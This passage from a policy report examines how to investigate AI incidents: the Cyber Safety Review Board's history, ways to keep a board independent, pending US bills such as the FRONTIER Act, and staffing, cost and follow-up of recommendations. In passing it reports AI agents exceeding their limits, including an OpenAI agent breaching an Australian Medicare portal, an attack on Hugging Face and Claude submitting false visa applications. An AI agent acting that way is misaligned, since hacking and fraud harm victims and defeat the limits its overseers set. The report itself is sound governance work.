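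None of the five legal forms handles cross-border incidents well. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the victim was in one country and the evidence was in another. Air accident investigators have a treaty under which the country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation and the country that built it has a right to take part. AI has no equivalent treaty, and many governments would have no investigators to send. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An invited non-profit could work for an Australian victim and an American developer at once, but only if the developer agreed.

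Countries can combine these forms. A coordination centre could receive incident reports, a board could investigate the worst events, and approved firms could lend the board staff when it is busy. A founder who can't wait for legislation would do best to start a non-profit with standing contracts and keep its procedures similar enough to a public board's that such a board could later adopt them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

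The United States has already tried a public review board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered it in May 2021, and PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the NTSB as the model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the board in February 2022. Its 15 members came from federal agencies and private companies, and all kept their other jobs. A senior DHS official chaired it.

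The board had few of the NTSB's powers. It couldn't subpoena anyone, and it couldn't open a case itself because only the president or the secretary of homeland security could convene it. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never published a review of SolarWinds. Such a review would have had to examine the government's own defences.

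The board's best work was its investigation of a 2023 breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also described how Microsoft had publicly suggested an explanation for the theft of the key, later found no evidence for it, and waited months to correct it. Microsoft did so in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

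The board had no subpoena power, but its report seriously embarrassed Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers. Two months later, Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. But Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily and had strong reasons to, since its customers included the agencies whose email the hackers had read. A developer with fewer government contracts might have declined to provide any documents.

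The members' other jobs caused difficulties too. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft for government business, so she took no part in the Microsoft review. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike but since left it, filled in for her. Stepping aside deals with the obvious conflict, but the board loses that member's expertise on the case. It doesn't work at all if most of the experts on a small board work for rivals, as they might in AI.

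The Biden administration wanted to establish the board in law. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have let two-thirds of the members convene the board without waiting for the president or the secretary. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board's future, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), in January 2024, but Congress did not pass the bill.

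In January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators wrote to the new secretary that the board was vital to national security, according to ExecutiveGov. No statute protected the board, so the department could end the investigation with a memo.

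### Protecting a public body from the government

Much of the debate about AI investigators concerns their independence from companies. A public board also needs protection from the government that funds it, because the government buys AI systems, promotes the industry and sometimes runs the tests that go wrong.

A similar problem arose at the Commerce Department in 2026. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, supposedly an independent division, had been told to report informally to a White House office. A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would place an AI Risk Board inside NIST, also part of the department, with members chosen by agency heads. A board there could examine a developer, but would find it harder to examine a decision by the White House or Commerce.

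The review board's history suggests several protections, starting with creation by statute, because a president can cancel an executive order but needs Congress to repeal a law. The statute should let the members open a case themselves and publish a report without anyone else's approval. It should also give them fixed terms that end in different years, so that no president can replace them all at once when their terms end.

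A rule that the president may remove members only for misconduct or neglect is worth having, but it may not protect them. NTSB members have such protection, yet in May 2025 President Trump removed the agency's vice chair, Alvin Brown. US courts have also become less willing to enforce these limits. The statute should therefore specify who runs the agency when seats are empty and let career staff finish investigations already under way.

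Funding is a less visible way to control a board. The NTSB must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what the agency asked for before any cuts. An AI board could follow the same rule and receive funding for several years at a time. Fees from developers would make the board less dependent on the yearly budget, provided that the law set the amount and developers couldn't withhold payment.

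Keeping a copy of the evidence outside the executive branch would also help. If the board had lodged its Salt Typhoon interviews and a draft factual report with a congressional committee, someone else could have continued the investigation.

### The proposals on the table

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the several relevant bills before it. The bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with a Democratic House majority.

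| Proposal | What it would do about investigations | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | Create a board with subpoenas to investigate hacks by AI agents | Introduced in September |
| Bipartisan review board bill | Create a cyber and AI review board | Proposed in November |
| FRONTIER Act | Create no board; let the Commerce Department order a private assessment after an incident | Introduced in July |
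| AI Kill Switch Act | Require incident reports and let DHS order a shutdown | Announced in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Set up channels between developers, government and outside researchers | Outline published in November |
| Industry standards body | Test models before release | Under discussion in September |

Senator Ed Markey's bill is the closest to the NTSB model. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the president would appoint the body's five members for five-year terms, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to one party. The body would have engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could also investigate near misses and gaps in federal oversight, but it would not assign legal fault.

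The board would review hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, a narrower scope than the bill's name suggests. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and it would count as critical infrastructure only if the term were read generously. The Medicare portal belongs to another country's government. Claude's false visa applications reached a federal website but involved no hacking. The near-miss clause might let the board review some of these cases, but it would be safer to let the members investigate any serious event in which an agent exceeded its limits.

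The November bill has support from both parties, so it or a successor has a better chance of passing than Markey's, which is a Democratic bill. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the November bill followed a series of technology outages, and that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. "Review board" could describe either Markey's design or the board that DHS dismissed, so the important question is whether the members can subpoena evidence, open their own cases and stay in office when the administration changes.

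The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed proposal, would instead require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to assess continuously whether the developer controls catastrophic risks well enough. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the bill, and its cosponsors include Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

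The bill would improve incident reporting. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred. "Loss of control" of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas California counts it only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified, though the bill doesn't define loss of control.

After such an incident, a new under secretary of commerce could order an extra assessment. The verifier would have a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any limits on its access. The investigators at OpenAI would have welcomed those terms. However, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill does not require it to reconstruct the event, identify the victims or explain to the public what happened.

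The bill doesn't require a different organisation to review an incident, so the verifier could also be investigating the failure of safeguards it had approved. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had already identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception gives verifiers a reason to put warnings in writing, but also a reason to blame the developer after an incident.

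Another criticism, made in the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, is that a single line in the definitions establishes the under secretary, who would have to write the rules and license the verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, who would have no fixed term, unlike Markey's board members. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, among other subjects, and was written with the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind.

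After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September with new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill that month.

Two other House proposals cover issues related to investigations. The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS order a developer to shut down, suspend or slow a model, and would require developers to keep the technical means to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's outline covers safety frameworks, automated AI research and civil penalties. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, according to a report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks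 fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The industry's plan would do least about investigations. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN's report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. That authority investigates its members and can demand their records, fine them and expel them. Brokers must belong to it to deal with the public. If the developers' body tested models but had no investigations or compulsory membership, it would be only a testing laboratory.

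### How many investigators, and at what price

A founder has to estimate how many staff these designs need. Suppose the responder takes on twelve investigations a year, each needing eight people for ten weeks. In the second half of 2026, five sets of events reached level 3 on the severity scale proposed earlier. That rate would produce about ten a year, so twelve leaves a little room for near misses. Eight people for ten weeks is far more than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, where three investigators published four weeks after agreeing terms. The larger team would also cover training, management decisions and the victims' side.

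We assume that each investigator works 44 weeks a year and can spend 70 per cent of that time on cases, with the rest going to exercises, research and following up old recommendations.

- Work needed: 12 × 8 × 10 = 960 person-weeks a year
- Time available per investigator: 44 × 0.7 = 30.8 weeks
- Investigators needed: 960 ÷ 30.8 ≈ 31

On average, 2.3 cases would be open at once (12 × 10 ÷ 52), but incidents don't arrive evenly. If they arrive randomly and independently, the number of open cases follows a Poisson distribution, and the responder would face more than four at once about 8 per cent of the time, or roughly one month a year.

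Of 31 investigators, about 26 are at work in a typical week after allowing for leave. The table shows how much they could take on if they all dropped their other duties.

| Cases open at once | Share of the year | Investigators needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 59% | Up to 16 | None |
| 3 | 20% | 24 | None, if other work stops |
| 4 | 12% | 32 | 6 |
| 5 or more | 8% | 40 or more | 14 or more |

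A staff of 31 is therefore enough for an average year overall, but too small for about a fifth of it. Hiring for the worst month would leave many people idle in other months, so a reserve of around 15 vetted outsiders makes more sense. Even 15 may be too few, because the calculation assumes that incidents are independent, and those in the summer of 2026 were clustered.

The NTSB's budget suggests a rough cost of $350,000 per employee, including pay, travel, laboratories and offices, based on its request of $145 million for operations and 416 employees. This estimate assumes that the responder also needs 14 people to take reports, run secure computers, edit, handle legal questions and track recommendations. The investigators valued the AI used in the OpenAI investigation at about $400,000, and each of the responder's investigations might use as much.

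- 31 investigators × $350,000 ≈ $10.9 million
- 14 other staff × $350,000 = $4.9 million
- 12 investigations × $400,000 of AI use = $4.8 million

The total is about $20.6 million a year, or $1.7 million per investigation. AI researchers earn more than most federal employees, so the first line is probably too low. If each investigator cost twice as much, the total would rise to about $31 million. The reserve would add to this in a bad year.

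Both figures fall within the $10 million to $50 million a year that Koivula and Tlaie expect their proposed levy on developers to raise. The commitments METR announced in August would cover the lower figure for nearly three and a half years. Money is therefore not the main obstacle, though its timing matters. A responder should hold at least a year's costs in reserve so that it can finish an investigation if a funder withdraws. It should also pay for its own AI use.

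### Following up recommendations

After publishing a report, investigators still need to check whether their recommendations are followed. Of the 25 recommendations in the review board's Microsoft report, 16 applied to Microsoft. DHS dismissed the board nine months after publication, so its members were no longer there to check them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless somebody also requires the companies to fix what the testers find.

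A recommendation is easier to track if it names one action, one owner and a test of success. For example, "Improve the isolation of agents" can stay open forever. It would be better to write "Stop agents in separate runs from writing to the same package store, and show that 1,000 test agents can't leave messages for each other", because the test shows whether the work is done.

The FRONTIER Act has a useful timetable for the next steps. A developer would have 14 days from receiving an assessment to describe what it had done or would do about each recommended correction. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough, and the developer would send a full response to the government within 30 days of the original assessment. A private responder could write the same deadlines into its contracts and publish the answers in a register like this one:

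| Status | When it applies | What the responder does next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The company agrees and gives a date | Tests the fix on that date |
| Alternative | The company proposes a different fix | Tests whether it removes the same cause |
| Completed | The fix has passed the responder's test | Repeats the test on the next major model |
| Refused | The company declines, or doesn't answer in time | Publishes the reasons, or their absence |
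| Overtaken | The company has retired the system | Checks whether its replacement has the same weakness |

The last status needs monitoring because developers replace models so often that a company could let nearly every recommendation lapse by waiting for the next release. A recommendation about a model's behaviour should apply to the model's successor until a test shows that the behaviour is gone.

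The responder should also include open recommendations when it calculates its success rate. Suppose companies have carried out 20 of its 40 recommendations and refused five, and 15 are still open. Counting only the closed ones, as the NTSB does, gives 80 per cent. Counting all 40 gives 50 per cent, and this figure falls when companies delay.

A company may be right to refuse a recommendation that would break another safeguard or cost far more than the harm it prevents. It should explain its refusal publicly, and the responder should withdraw the recommendation if the explanation is good. If it isn't, a private responder has to find someone with more power to enforce the recommendation.

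The responder can first tell the people the refusal leaves at risk, such as customers, owners of connected systems and other users of the same test supplier. Insurers and government buyers can make the fix a condition of their next contract. For models on the European market, the responder can send the file to the European Commission's AI Office, since the Commission can order restrictions. In the United States, it could go to the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices. At the December hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, urged Congress to make more use of such existing powers. A company that publicly accepts a recommendation and then quietly ignores it has arguably deceived its customers, so the responder has reason to get acceptances in writing and publish them.

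A company that openly refuses a recommendation is harder to act against this way, because it hasn't promised anything. Even the FRONTIER Act would mostly penalise a developer for failing to answer, at up to $1 million a day, and would leave the question of when a correction becomes compulsory to later regulations. The commerce secretary could restrict a model under the bill's emergency powers, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which few recommendations would involve. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring a regulator to decide within, say, 90 days whether to make a refused recommendation binding, and to publish its reasons either way.
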